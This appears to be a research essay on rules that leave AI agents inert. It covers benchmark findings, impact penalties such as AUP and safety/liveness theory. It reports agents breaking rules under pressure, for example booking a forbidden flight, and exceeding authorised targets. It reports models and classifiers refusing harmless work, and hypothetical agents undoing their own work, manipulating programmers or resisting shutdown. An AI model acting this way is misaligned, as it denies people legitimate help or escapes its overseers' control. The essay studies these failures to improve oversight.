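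The program around the model mattered even more. With the same model, Sonnet 4.6, the rate of unauthorised actions ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the agent program. The lowest rates came from OpenHands, which asks before it continues. That fallback seems to have helped more here than the model's own judgement.

### When a model cannot satisfy both the rule and the task

Language models also face situations where every useful option is forbidden. Jiang and Tang (2026) built several in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*. In one, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning, under a strict rule against air travel. The agent found from the train timetables that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. When the request stressed urgency, the agent acknowledged the rule but booked a flight "as an exception". Without the urgent language, it apologised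 and explained that no permitted route existed.

Under high pressure, the share of rules that GPT-4o obeyed fell on average from 71.1% to 54.5%, while its success at the task rose from 60.9% to 69.0%. Its obedience fell slightly further when it was asked to check its own plan for violations before acting. Jiang and Tang found that the more capable models wrote more elaborate justifications for breaking the rule.

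The owner had written "no air travel" as a hard constraint, but the agent treated it as a penalty. When the trip seemed important enough, its value outweighed the penalty. A ban on self-modification might fail in the same way. An assistant told that Priya's meeting will save the company could decide that the ban has an exception.

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 newer models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was fine to carry out and the other was nearly identical but contained a reason to hold back, such as contradictory instructions. An agent that always refuses gets half the tasks right but none of the pairs, so scoring by pair does not reward refusing everything. On average, the agents acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but correctly held back on only 59.1% of the rest. Tasks with contradictory constraints were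 among the hardest. The agents carried out 90% of the workable versions and held back on 41% of the contradictory ones. When given a contradictory request to rebook a flight, seven models cancelled the original booking before they noticed the problem.

In 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it took no harmful action but never said that it was declining. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the user learns nothing. If an assistant silently obeyed the literal ban, Priya would probably assume that it was arranging her meeting. An assistant that told her its rules prevent it from booking anything would be no more useful at first, but its reply would soon lead someone to change the rule.

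More recent models may stay within limits much more consistently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond its authorised target to complete it. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The system card also notes that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

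This progress has both benefits and drawbacks when a ban is badly worded. A model that treats limits as negotiable will probably work around the literal ban and book the meetings, whereas a model that respects every limit could end up doing nothing. In the second case, the model's sense of what the rule is for protects the owner, and firmness under pressure doesn't show whether a model has it.

### Needless refusals and where they come from

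Researchers have measured in detail one kind of unhelpful caution called *needless refusal*, in which a model turns down a harmless request, often because it resembles a dangerous one. A typical example is refusing to explain how to kill a computer process.

The models themselves now rarely refuse harmless requests on the standard tests. In August 2026, Jordan gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public collections. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that the older collections of harmless prompts have become close to useless for telling models apart, because so few refusals remain. Anthropic reported very low rates of needless refusal by Fable 5 itself on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. OpenAI says that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors and handles harmful ones more safely.

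This is mildly reassuring about the literal ban, since it shows that training can teach a model to look past alarming words. But the prompts in these collections contain a suspicious phrase and no rule. A model's answer to a question about how to kill a process doesn't show what it would do if its owner had explicitly forbidden nearly every action.

*EnigmaForge* (2026) tested models on puzzles hidden in stories. Anthropic's content filter, which is separate from the model, blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. On the 14 attempts that got through and produced an answer, the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 out of 1, and some of those puzzles were among the hardest in the set. GPT-6 Astra had no blocked attempts. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles in the benchmark's formal version but answered some of those written as prose, so presentation mattered as well as content.

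*GlobeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can simulate environments in text, found less extreme rates across a wider set of tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused 80.2% of the items and Fable 5.1 refused 40.9%. Most of Fable 5.1's refusals were about computing. It declined 374 of 526 coding items but only 11 of 334 games. *GlobeBench* notes that safety classifiers, programs that sort requests into dangerous and safe, can also block ordinary work such as IT administration. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking, and acknowledged that its classifiers would "continue to block some benign or borderline uses".

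These filters resemble the monitor that stopped the office assistant from opening its mail. Both are separate programs that test every request, so even a capable model can't help with a request that is blocked before reaching it. But Anthropic's filters look only for certain dangerous topics, and most games got through. The company can therefore narrow them, and the lower rate for Fable 5.1 suggests it has. A monitor that enforced the behavioural test would have no safe topics to let through. Still, the filters make it more plausible that if the literal ban ever makes a modern assistant inert, the most likely cause will be a crude check outside the model, even when the model understands what the owner meant.

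A refusal can also lead to more refusals. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) put examples of refused requests into the context of seven open models and then gave them ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B refused none of the tasks with no examples, 0.9% with one, 9.2% with five, and 14.8% with twenty. Qwen3-30B barely changed, reaching 0.8%, while a small Gemma model that already refused 15.7% of ordinary tasks rose to 20.8%. In Jordan's experiment, a refusal made Opus 5 more likely to comply with the next request. After refusing a large request, it granted a smaller version 65.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% when the smaller request came first. Gemini 3.1 Pro became less likely to grant the smaller request after a refusal, dropping from 24.7% to 1.7%.

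The office assistant could therefore keep refusing requests after the rule is gone. Suppose it spends a morning telling people that it cannot book their meetings because it must not modify itself, and the owner deletes the ban at noon. The morning's refusals are still in the assistant's context and perhaps in its notes file, and with some models they would make it more likely to refuse the next request.

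## Do-nothing solutions in impact measures

Researchers working on side effects had already encountered the inert agent. A system that pursues one goal can damage things the goal doesn't mention. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) note that shutting down the internet is one way to filter spam, and that killing a patient and destroying every cell in their body is one way to get rid of a cancer. No designer can list every such outcome in advance. An impact measure avoids the need for a list by penalising large changes of any kind. Introducing an interview with Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who worked on two of these measures, Filan (2021) describes the idea as minimising large effects that the system doesn't strictly need for its objective.

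A system can't do anything useful without changing something, so a penalty on change that stops an AI from shutting down the internet may also stop it from filtering spam.

### Reward, distance and baseline

In 2021, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, wrote most of the existing proposals as a single formula:

R(s) = R_task(s) − λ · d(s, b).

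Here s is the state of the world, R_task(s) is the reward the designer specified, and b is the baseline state with which the designer compares s. The function d measures the distance between the two states, and λ is the penalty weight. The formula has the same form as the penalty on self-modification, with distance from a baseline in place of the self-modification score.

The designer has to choose b, d and λ. With the *inaction baseline*, b is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. With the *stepwise inaction baseline*, b is the state that would follow if the agent kept its earlier actions but did nothing at the latest step. Under the stepwise baseline, the null action always has a distance of zero, however the designer defines d. The agent takes another action only if the reward for that action outweighs the penalty for its distance, and otherwise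 does nothing.

### Lowering the penalty until the AI acts

Armstrong and Levinstein's version, which came earlier, is

U = u − μR,

where u scores the task, R scores the impact and μ is the penalty weight. They put an upper limit on u so that no gain can be large enough to pay for an enormous impact.

Their baseline is a world in which nobody managed to switch the AI on. To make this a real possibility, they suggest sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares what is likely if the signal got through with what is likely if it didn't. One version of R uses millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that the signal makes to the probability of any combination of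 these facts. They hope that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of these facts. The designer has to leave out facts that depend too directly on the AI, such as its own electricity use.

Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that the obvious way to choose μ is safe. An operator would start with a value so large that the AI does nothing, then reduce it until the AI does something useful. The operator might lower μ a million times with no result, and the next reduction might skip the safe values and reach a dangerous one.

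Suppose the spam filter's task score runs from 0 to 1. Doing nothing scores 0 and has no impact. Filtering messages one at a time scores 0.9 and has an impact of 1, while shutting down the internet scores 1 and has an impact of 101. Filtering beats doing nothing if 0.9 − μ is more than 0, so μ must be below 0.9. It beats the shutdown if 0.9 − μ is more than 1 − 101μ, so μ must be above 0.001. The operator can therefore choose from a wide range of values, anywhere between 0.001 and 0.9.

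Armstrong and Levinstein mainly worry that useful work may never have such a small impact. If people can tell that a powerful AI has done something, they will report and comment on it, and the news might affect AI research, economic policy or philosophy. Suppose filtering messages therefore has an impact of 95, while the shutdown still has an impact of 101.

| μ | Do nothing | Filter messages | Shut down the internet | What the AI does |
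|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.02 | Nothing |
| 0.01 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.01 | Nothing |
| 0.009 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.091 | Shuts down the internet |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.425 | 0.495 | Shuts down the internet |

As the operator lowers μ, the AI goes directly from doing nothing to shutting down the internet. No value of μ makes it filter messages, just as no penalty weight made the office assistant work carefully when the penalty counted a calendar entry as much as a new goal.

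Even when a safe range exists, the operator can miss it. If filtering has an impact of 80, the safe values lie between about 0.005 and 0.011. An operator who lowers μ by 0.02 at a time will go from 0.02, where the AI does nothing, to 0, where there is no penalty. Lindner and colleagues point out that any fixed step may skip the useful values. Halving μ each time is better because it can't skip a range whose top is more than twice its bottom, but the operator doesn't know how wide the range is and will discover that μ is too low only after seeing what the AI does.

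The guarantee in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which the office assistant satisfied by doing nothing, would give the operator a lower limit for μ. The largest possible gain over doing nothing is 1, and the only harmful option, the shutdown, has an impact of 101, so any μ above 1/101 (about 0.0099) rules it out. If filtering has an impact of 1, the AI still works at a wide range of settings above that limit, but if filtering has an impact of 95, the AI does nothing at every setting the guarantee covers. The operator also has to know the impact of the mildest harmful option, which is hard when the AI can think of options its designers cannot.

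Armstrong and Levinstein therefore look for ways to exempt the results that people want. They think this is more promising than listing harms, since designers usually have a clearer idea of the benefit they want. Their simplest method leaves the content of the AI's message out of the impact calculation. If the AI is off, another device sends a random message, and the penalty compares only worlds in which the same message went out. The AI can then send useful advice without penalty, but the measure does not make the advice safe.

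Another method exempts the AI's success from the impact penalty. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random selector recommends one if the AI is off. A year later, the owners announce whether the recommended stock did better than all the others. The penalty compares only worlds in which the announcement was favourable. Such an announcement is possible without the AI, because the random selector has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, and the AI's job is to make it likely.

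In their most elaborate scheme, two AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each supplies one coordinate and considers only worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI can supply the right coordinate and still calculate that its impact is low. With both coordinates, the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other, because each would have to explain away the evidence that the other is running.

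The AI also has to estimate R from its own forecasts. Armstrong and Levinstein ask what would happen if it modified the part of itself that makes these estimates. An AI committed to low impact should want its future versions to stay committed, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't find this argument fully reassuring, because a badly written definition of R might change in meaning when the estimator changes.

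### When every action affects everything

Armstrong and Levinstein give an example of a harmless action with a huge effect. An AI serves an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, the voter then chooses Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins the election by that one vote. Most people would not call serving apricots a high-impact action, since any number of small things could have swung an election that close. But a measure that simply compares the two resulting worlds will register a large difference, because a different candidate wins in each.

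On a small enough scale, every action is like this. Arbital's *Low impact* describes how twitching a thumb shifts some atoms, whose gravity then pulls very slightly on atoms on the other side of the galaxy. If the measure counts the things an action affects, every action affects everything in its future and gets the maximum score. Because every action gets the same penalty, the AI behaves as if it had none.

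This happens only if the null action also gets the maximum score. If the designer exempts the null action, the result depends on the penalty weight, as it did for the office assistant. The AI does nothing if the weight is high, and takes the action with the largest reward, regardless of the damage, if the weight is low. Lindner and colleagues describe the same dilemma in environments that are very sensitive to the agent's actions.

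Measuring how far atoms move, instead of counting how many move, solves the problem in the thumb example but not in the case of weather, where tiny disturbances grow until they rearrange the whole atmosphere. If an AI will move all the air molecules whatever it does, this measure gives it no reason to avoid moving them in a way that serves its goal, even if that causes a hurricane. Arbital calls this *chaotic permissiveness*.

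Tests may not reveal the problem. Early in its development, an AI might have a simple picture of the world in which moving a box affects little besides the box. Its penalty would separate large effects from small ones, and its designers would see the careful behaviour they wanted. Once the AI learned enough physics to conclude that all its actions affect everything, the penalty would stop working. Arbital warns that by then the AI might be too intelligent to shut down. If the null action were exempt and the penalty weight high, the same discovery would make a useful AI stop acting, which is less dangerous but just as hard to predict from the tests.

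Better prediction therefore strengthens the incentive to do nothing. Suppose a robot has to cross a courtyard, and its impact measure is how much crossing changes the probability of rain on a certain day next month. A robot that knows little about weather puts the chance of rain at 30% whether it crosses or waits, so the measured impact of crossing is zero. A robot with a perfect model of the atmosphere predicts rain if it crosses, because of the air it disturbs, and a dry day if it waits, so the measured impact of the same walk is 100 percentage points.

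Lindner and colleagues don't recommend making the robot worse at forecasting, because it has to foresee side effects to avoid them. They also point out that sensitivity matters most for what they call *typical* actions, the ones an agent needs for many tasks, such as moving. The robot can still do most of its work if the penalty only stops it from firing an onboard weapon with unpredictable consequences, but it can't work if the penalty stops it from moving.

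Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing the world more coarsely, so that the position of a molecule doesn't count. But even a coarse description would include whether it rains, which still depends on the robot's walk. A capable AI might also improve its description of the world to make better predictions, and then its designers would no longer control the level of detail.

Comparing probabilities instead of single futures is a more promising idea, which Lindner and colleagues take from Armstrong and Levinstein. The robot's walk is one of countless small disturbances, like gusts of wind and passing birds. If the measure averages over everything that could have happened apart from the robot's choice, the chance of rain is about 30% whether the robot crosses or waits. A machine built to cause storms would still raise that chance. Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact measure that had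 implemented this idea.

Arbital raises the concern that a measure that counts only foreseeable effects might let an AI release poison as long as the AI didn't know who would be hurt. Averaging seems to avoid this problem if the measure includes totals, because the expected number of deaths goes up even when nobody can name the victims. But then someone has to think of including deaths, and the measure starts to look like the list of harms it was supposed to replace.

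### When the baseline is unsafe

This assumes that an inert system is at least harmless, which is usually true for a cleaning robot. Lindner and colleagues' counterexample is an AI driving a car on a motorway, where doing nothing probably leads to a crash. The stepwise baseline compares steering with not steering at each step, so the AI is penalised for preventing the crash. If the penalty weight is high enough, the AI stops steering. The inaction baseline has the same problem if the AI takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

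The designer could use a different baseline, such as pulling over safely, but choosing one takes expert knowledge of each task. Lindner and colleagues consider finding safe baselines for such tasks an open problem that must be solved before impact penalties are used there.

Even where doing nothing is safe, using it as a baseline can make an agent undo its own work, which is called *offsetting*. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a vase on a moving conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless an agent takes it off, which earns the agent a reward. Because the vase breaks in the inaction baseline, an intact vase counts as an impact. The agent therefore does best by taking the vase off, collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt. In Arbital's version, an AI cures cancer and then keeps the world's annual death statistics where they would have been without the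 cure.

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive, because the comparison restarts at each step from a world where the vase is already safe. But it also removes the incentive for the kinds of offsetting that people want. For example, an agent that goes shopping has to open the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. If the impact measure looks ahead to later effects, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it.

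The two vases differ because saving the first is the purpose of the task, while opening the door is only a step on the way to the shop. A formula that compares states of the world doesn't include this distinction. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed using the inaction baseline, which permits all offsetting, and rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, so that it gains nothing by undoing the result. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent the undoing may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects. Many tasks also have no clear moment of completion, and an agent that keeps earning rewards after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off.

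An agent that is supposed to keep the world close to a baseline can also have motives to intervene extensively, which Arbital calls *stasis incentives*. An AI might edit its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. It might build a weather-control system to keep its later actions from disturbing the weather again, or spread through other galaxies to keep everything there as expected. The office assistant that blocked its own updates had a similar motive, because its goal was to stay unmodified. Raising the penalty weight to make such an AI more cautious gives it a stronger reason to interfere.

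Comparing an AI's actions with the null action can also hide a large impact. Armstrong noticed that if two AIs share a task and either would take over if the other stopped, each can reason that doing nothing would lead to almost the same result. Each then counts as having almost no impact, however much they do together.

### Measuring lost options

Two measures are meant to avoid saturation by counting what an agent could still do instead of what has changed. *Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues published in 2019, is the average reduction in the number of states the agent can reach, compared with a baseline.

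Suppose a robot in a small warehouse has to get past a crate. If it does nothing, it could still bring about any of 20 arrangements of the room. If it pushes the crate into a corner and can't get it out again, only 8 remain, and the penalty is the fraction lost, 12/20, or 0.6. If it pushes the crate along a wall and can push it back, all 20 remain and the penalty is zero. With a reward of 1 for getting past, the robot will take the reversible route at any penalty weight. If the corner is the only way through, the robot does nothing when the weight is above about 1.67, because 1.67 × 0.6 is roughly 1, which cancels the reward.

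This measure improves on counting affected atoms, since the robot can move around freely as long as it can put things back. But the measure depends on how the room is described. If the description includes the position of every air molecule, the robot can never restore an arrangement exactly, so pushing the crate along the wall gets the same penalty as pushing it into the corner.

The other measure is *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, which Turner (2018) introduced in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. It asks how well an agent could achieve a range of goals after an action, compared with how well it could have achieved them after doing nothing. In simplified form,

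penalty(a) = average over goals u of |Q_u(∅) − Q_u(a)|,

where ∅ is the null action and Q_u(a) is the best score, between 0 and 1, that the agent could expect on goal u after action a. The bars make gains count as well as losses. An agent that becomes better at everything has gained power, and Turner wanted the measure to limit that too.

To set the size of the penalty, the designer picks a tiny reference action, such as using a small device to make one paperclip, and calls its penalty one unit. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

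task score − penalty(a) / (N × unit),

where N is its impact budget. A small N therefore corresponds to a large penalty weight.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* describes an agent whose task is to get paint on the floor. It can knock over a paint bucket, or it can enter a closet through a door that opens only one way. The table shows how well the agent could achieve each of four goals after each action.

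| Goal | After doing nothing | After spilling the paint | After entering the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint on the floor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No paint on the floor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Being in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Being outside the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *Penalty* | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With a unit of 0.5 and a budget of 1, spilling the paint is worth 1 − 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. Entering the closet is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent spills the paint and then stops. With a budget of N, spilling the paint is worth 1 − 0.5/N. This is zero when N is 0.5 and negative when N is smaller, so the agent does nothing at any budget below 0.5.

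The same arithmetic gives AUP its main safety guarantee. A task score can't be higher than 1, so an action with a scaled penalty above 1 always scores lower than doing nothing. In another of the post's examples, an agent expects with 95% probability that a human will try to switch it off. The measure covers three goals, including the agent's own. Disabling the switch would let the agent achieve any of them in all those cases, so the penalty is 0.95. With the same unit and budget, the scaled penalty is 1.9, so the agent leaves the switch alone, even if being switched off would keep it from finishing its task. The guarantee no longer holds once N is above 1.9. AUP also rules out any useful work with a scaled penalty above 1.

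AUP can make an agent inert by design. The formula divides by the unit, which can be zero, for example when the agent is certain that someone will shut it down soon whatever it does. AUP then assigns a penalty of 1.01 to every action except the null action, so the agent has to do nothing. The agent can report this so that its operators can take it offline. An all-powerful agent would also become inert. It could reverse anything it did, so making a paperclip wouldn't change its abilities and the unit would be zero.

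Turner proposed to start with a small N and slowly increase it, stopping as soon as the system became useful. This is Armstrong and Levinstein's plan with a setting that is easier to interpret, since an operator has some idea of what a budget of five paperclips means. As with their plan, nobody knows what the next increase will allow until someone tries it. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, added that people would be tempted to keep increasing N, and Turner agreed.

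### Experiments in small worlds

The first tests of AUP used gridworlds, which are simple computer games on a board of squares. Seven of the games each had a different trap. The agent had to reach a goal without pushing a block into a corner, breaking a vase, running over a dog or disabling its own off-switch. It also had to leave a person's sushi alone, rescue an object from a conveyor belt without putting it back, and break through an obstacle only if the building was on fire. Turner compared an AUP agent with one that only maximised reward. Both planned using a simulator of the game.

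The AUP agent generally did what Turner wanted, though Turner thought only the off-switch game clearly showed its advantages. Turner expected relative reachability to fail that game but pass the other six. A simpler AUP agent, which learned from experience instead of planning, had trouble with the dog and the off-switch because its method could not compare the results of waiting for more than one step.

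Even the planning agent behaved oddly around the dog, waiting until near the end of its plan to cross the dog's path. AUP evaluates each action as if the agent would do nothing afterwards, and an agent that stepped into the path and then stopped might cause an accident, even though its full plan was harmless. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the same fault with an agent that will find jumping very dangerous because it isn't allowed to plan its landing when it calculates the penalty. Such an agent avoids any task that is risky to leave half done, including much ordinary work.

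*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports later gridworld experiments in which AUP led to careful but effective behaviour even when the other goals were random. The reasoning is that designers often correct a badly specified reward after they see a mistake, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible. For example, a factory robot can return after going to the wrong place, but it can't repair expensive equipment it has broken. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue random goals will probably also keep its ability to pursue the corrected goal.

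The follow-up tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of larger worlds based on the Game of Life, in which patterns can keep changing after an agent disturbs them. AUP needed only a single random goal to avoid side effects there, with little extra computation and no loss in task performance. Turner presents this as evidence that the method scales beyond gridworlds.

These results show that an impact penalty does not have to make an agent inert. At least in a simple world, an agent can finish its task and do less damage. The results are much weaker evidence about saturation, because a step in a gridworld has no far-reaching effects, such as changes to the weather, and none of the agents had a model detailed enough to trace its effects on everything else. Arbital and Lindner and colleagues were worried about a highly capable agent in the real world, which is much more complex than a gridworld.

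### Whether a measure can do without human values

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a broader objection in comments on Turner's work. Shah argued that no impact measure can be *objective* (independent of human values), prevent every catastrophe, and still let the AI do useful things.

Shah's example was a measure that gives a fixed penalty of 1.01 to every action except doing nothing. If the best possible task score is 1 and doing nothing scores 0, the best an action can achieve is −0.01, so the AI always does nothing. This measure doesn't refer to human values, and it prevents every catastrophe the AI might cause by acting. In a separate thread, Shah used a penalty of 2 to make the same argument about a list of requirements that Turner had published for impact measures. By Shah's count, the fixed penalty met every requirement except being a "natural kind", meaning a concept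 that makes intuitive sense.

Turner replied that the list included natural kind, which the fixed penalty failed, but was also thinking of adding a requirement about usefulness. Shah answered that people disagree about what is natural, and that "any action that's different from inaction is impactful" sounds natural enough. Nobody disagrees that a measure is bad if it stops an AI from doing anything. Shah seems right about this. If a system that does nothing can satisfy a list of safety requirements, the list needs a separate requirement that the system work, and Turner's own failsafe shows how easily a serious proposal can come to include a fixed penalty. AUP also applied the 1.01 penalty to any action expected to increase the size of the unit, to stop the agent from loosening its own budget. Shah pointed out that this might rule out half of all actions, and Turner called it a great point.

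Turner and Shah disagreed more deeply about whether usefulness and safety are compatible without human values. Turner said that nobody had yet named a goal that AUP could not achieve in a low-impact way. Shah offered a possible example, though only as a weak claim: designing a robot to care for elderly people. A good design might also teach people something that helps them build a dangerous AI, so a measure strict enough to prevent that might block the design. Shah also gave the example of the board game Go. Even if people had cared intensely about AI never beating them at Go, an objective measure would have allowed a program that plays it, because the program moves very little matter. Turner replied that anyone making this argument should first describe a terrible outcome with a low objective impact, which Turner had not yet seen anyone do.

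Neither example settles the question, since the first is speculative and the second depends on values that people don't have. Lindner and colleagues give a more practical example. An AI runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for each kilogram of waste. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste, and another produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. The measure favours the toxic reaction because it penalises waste by weight, whether or not anyone minds it. Changing λ doesn't help. With a high λ, the AI shuts the plant down, and with a lower one, it runs the plant but may poison the surroundings. The designer can solve this by giving toxic waste a higher penalty, but that requires a judgement about what is harmful to people.

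Another commenter doubted that low impact was the right aim. People want AI to help them negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage a fast-changing world, all of which have large effects. The commenter expected things to go wrong gradually, as people lost track of what was happening, and didn't see why that would have more objective impact than the help people wanted.

Turner also warned against believing claims about every possible measure, since researchers had been too pessimistic about impact measures before, and one person had developed AUP in two months. Shah conceded that the claim was unproved, but still wanted anyone making a new proposal to explain why the argument did not apply to it. In March 2019 Shah wrote more mildly that the three properties are hard to combine and that impact measures usually do little to address usefulness.

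Turner's confidence fell as well. In 2018, Turner saw good reason to hope for a version of AUP that would be safe for very advanced AI. Turner later added a note to the list of requirements, no longer endorsing it as a way to grade impact measures. At the end of a later series of posts, Turner gave a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists. In the 2022 dissertation, Turner presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and does not claim to have a method that reliably prevents AI from seeking power. These changes do not mean that Turner accepted Shah's claim that the three properties are incompatible.

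Designers could use an impact measure without accepting inaction by having people judge the difficult cases. Arbital suggests that a measure could rank the effects of a plan by size, so that the operators could approve or reject the large ones. Lindner and colleagues propose treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback. The system running the chemical plant could then ask about the waste before choosing a reaction. This approach gives up independence from human values only for the effects that the measure flags. It also needs a measure that can tell large effects from small ones, because with a saturated measure the system would ask the operators about every action.

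## What the two failures share and where they differ

An assistant that obeys the literal ban by leaving its mail unopened fails in much the same way as a spam filter that keeps its impact low by filtering nothing. Computer scientists described the general pattern in the 1970s while looking for ways to prove that programs work. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties such a proof must establish into two kinds: *safety* properties, which state that something will not happen, and *liveness* properties, which state that something must happen.

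In Lamport's example, one program adds messages to a buffer with room for a fixed number of them, and another program removes them. The safety property is that the first never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one. If neither program ever runs, the buffer stays empty and the property holds. Liveness is harder to prove, because the proof has to rule out runs in which one of the programs never gets a turn.

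Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do. The rule "never modify yourself" limits what a system is allowed to do, but it doesn't require the system to do anything.

### Why an idle program is usually safe

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a program as an endless sequence of states, σ, and a program that stops repeats its last state forever. A property P is a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. P is a safety property if every run outside it goes wrong at some definite step and cannot recover:

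if σ ∉ P, then for some i, σᵢβ ∉ P for every β,

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ and β is any continuation. P is a liveness property if success is still possible after any opening stretch α:

for every α, there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

The literal ban is a safety property, because a violation can't be undone. Saving the note about Priya at 9:30 changes the assistant, even if it deletes the note at 9:31. A limit such as "never let your impact exceed 1" is also a safety property. "The assistant eventually books Priya's meeting" is a liveness property, because the assistant could still book the meeting no matter how long it has waited. An impact penalty is neither, because it trades impact against reward.

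These definitions explain why the monitor's log was of little help to the owner. A finite log can prove that the assistant broke a safety property but not that it broke a liveness property, because the assistant might still start work later, even after a year of doing nothing. The owner can get around this by setting a deadline. "The assistant books the meeting by noon on Wednesday" is a safety property, because if noon passes without a booking, nothing the assistant does later can change that. An inert assistant will break this property, and the log will show that it missed the deadline.

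An idle program satisfies most safety properties, but not all. Alpern and Schneider count freedom from deadlock as a safety property, and programs violate it when they get stuck waiting for one another. They also mention the property that a variable's value differs between every two successive states, which an idle program violates at once. A car that does nothing on a motorway soon breaks the rule "never leave your lane". An assistant whose log grows while it waits breaks a literal ban on self-modification if the log counts as part of the assistant.

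Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L be the set of all runs except those in S but not in P. The intersection of S and L is P. L is a liveness property because otherwise every continuation of some opening stretch would be in S but not in P, and removing those runs from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P.

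This proof is useful to a rule-writer because of the order of its steps. It starts with everything the owner wants, including the finished work, and derives the prohibitions from that, so S allows an opening stretch only if the run can still end well. A designer who writes the ban first and adds "book the meetings" afterwards has no such assurance. An assistant can satisfy either "never change your internal state" or "eventually book the meeting" alone, but it cannot satisfy both if booking changes its state. Shah similarly complained that Turner's list of requirements for impact measures had no separate requirement that the system do anything useful.

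### The least restrictive controller

Engineers who design controllers for factories face this problem, because a controller that stops every machine prevents every accident. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham survey *supervisory control*, a theory they founded in the 1980s. It deals with systems that change through separate events, such as a machine starting, finishing or breaking down. A *supervisor* watches the events and can disable all except those that are uncontrollable. For example, it can stop an operator from starting a machine but can't stop the machine from breaking down.

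*Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) lists what a designer wants from a supervisor. The supervisor must keep the system within the safety requirement without disabling any uncontrollable event. It must be *nonblocking*, meaning that the system can still complete its task from any point it can reach. It must also be *maximally permissive*, meaning that it allows everything any other acceptable supervisor would allow.

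Suppose a designer builds a supervisor for the office assistant and requires the approval setting to stay on. There are four events. Priya can send a request, which is uncontrollable. The assistant can book a meeting, write a note or switch off the setting, and the supervisor can disable any of these. A task is complete when no request is waiting.

| What the supervisor disables | Setting stays on? | Can the assistant always finish? | Least restrictive? |
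|---|---|---|---|
| Booking, notes and switching off the setting | Yes | No | No |
| Notes and switching off the setting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Switching off the setting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing | No | Yes | Not acceptable |

The supervisor in the top row produces the inert assistant. It fails the nonblocking test because Priya can send a request that the assistant cannot complete. If the supervisor could also block her requests, it would pass, because there would be no requests to leave unfinished. Maximal permissiveness would still exclude it, because the supervisor in the third row allows more and is just as safe.

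A supervisor can also meet its requirement and still let the system get permanently stuck. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) gives the example of a machine that breaks down repeatedly. The supervisor forbids dismantling the machine until it has broken down a certain number of times, then allows dismantling and forbids repair. This meets the requirement, but once someone dismantles the machine, the system can never complete its task. The same supervisor would be nonblocking, meaning the system could always still complete its task, if the machine could be reassembled.

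The theory also gives a sensible result when no good supervisor exists. The procedure in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) returns the least restrictive nonblocking supervisor if one exists and an empty supervisor otherwise. If the designer replaces the requirement about the approval setting with the literal ban, and booking counts as a change, the procedure returns an empty supervisor. The designer then learns, before Priya has sent any messages, that the rule and the job are incompatible.

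Maximal permissiveness is probably the most useful idea for a rule-writer to borrow, but it removes only restrictions that the requirement does not need, so it can't narrow a requirement that is itself too broad. Someone also has to list the events in advance. The third supervisor would not stop the assistant from writing a note that waives approval, because nobody listed that note separately from the harmless ones.

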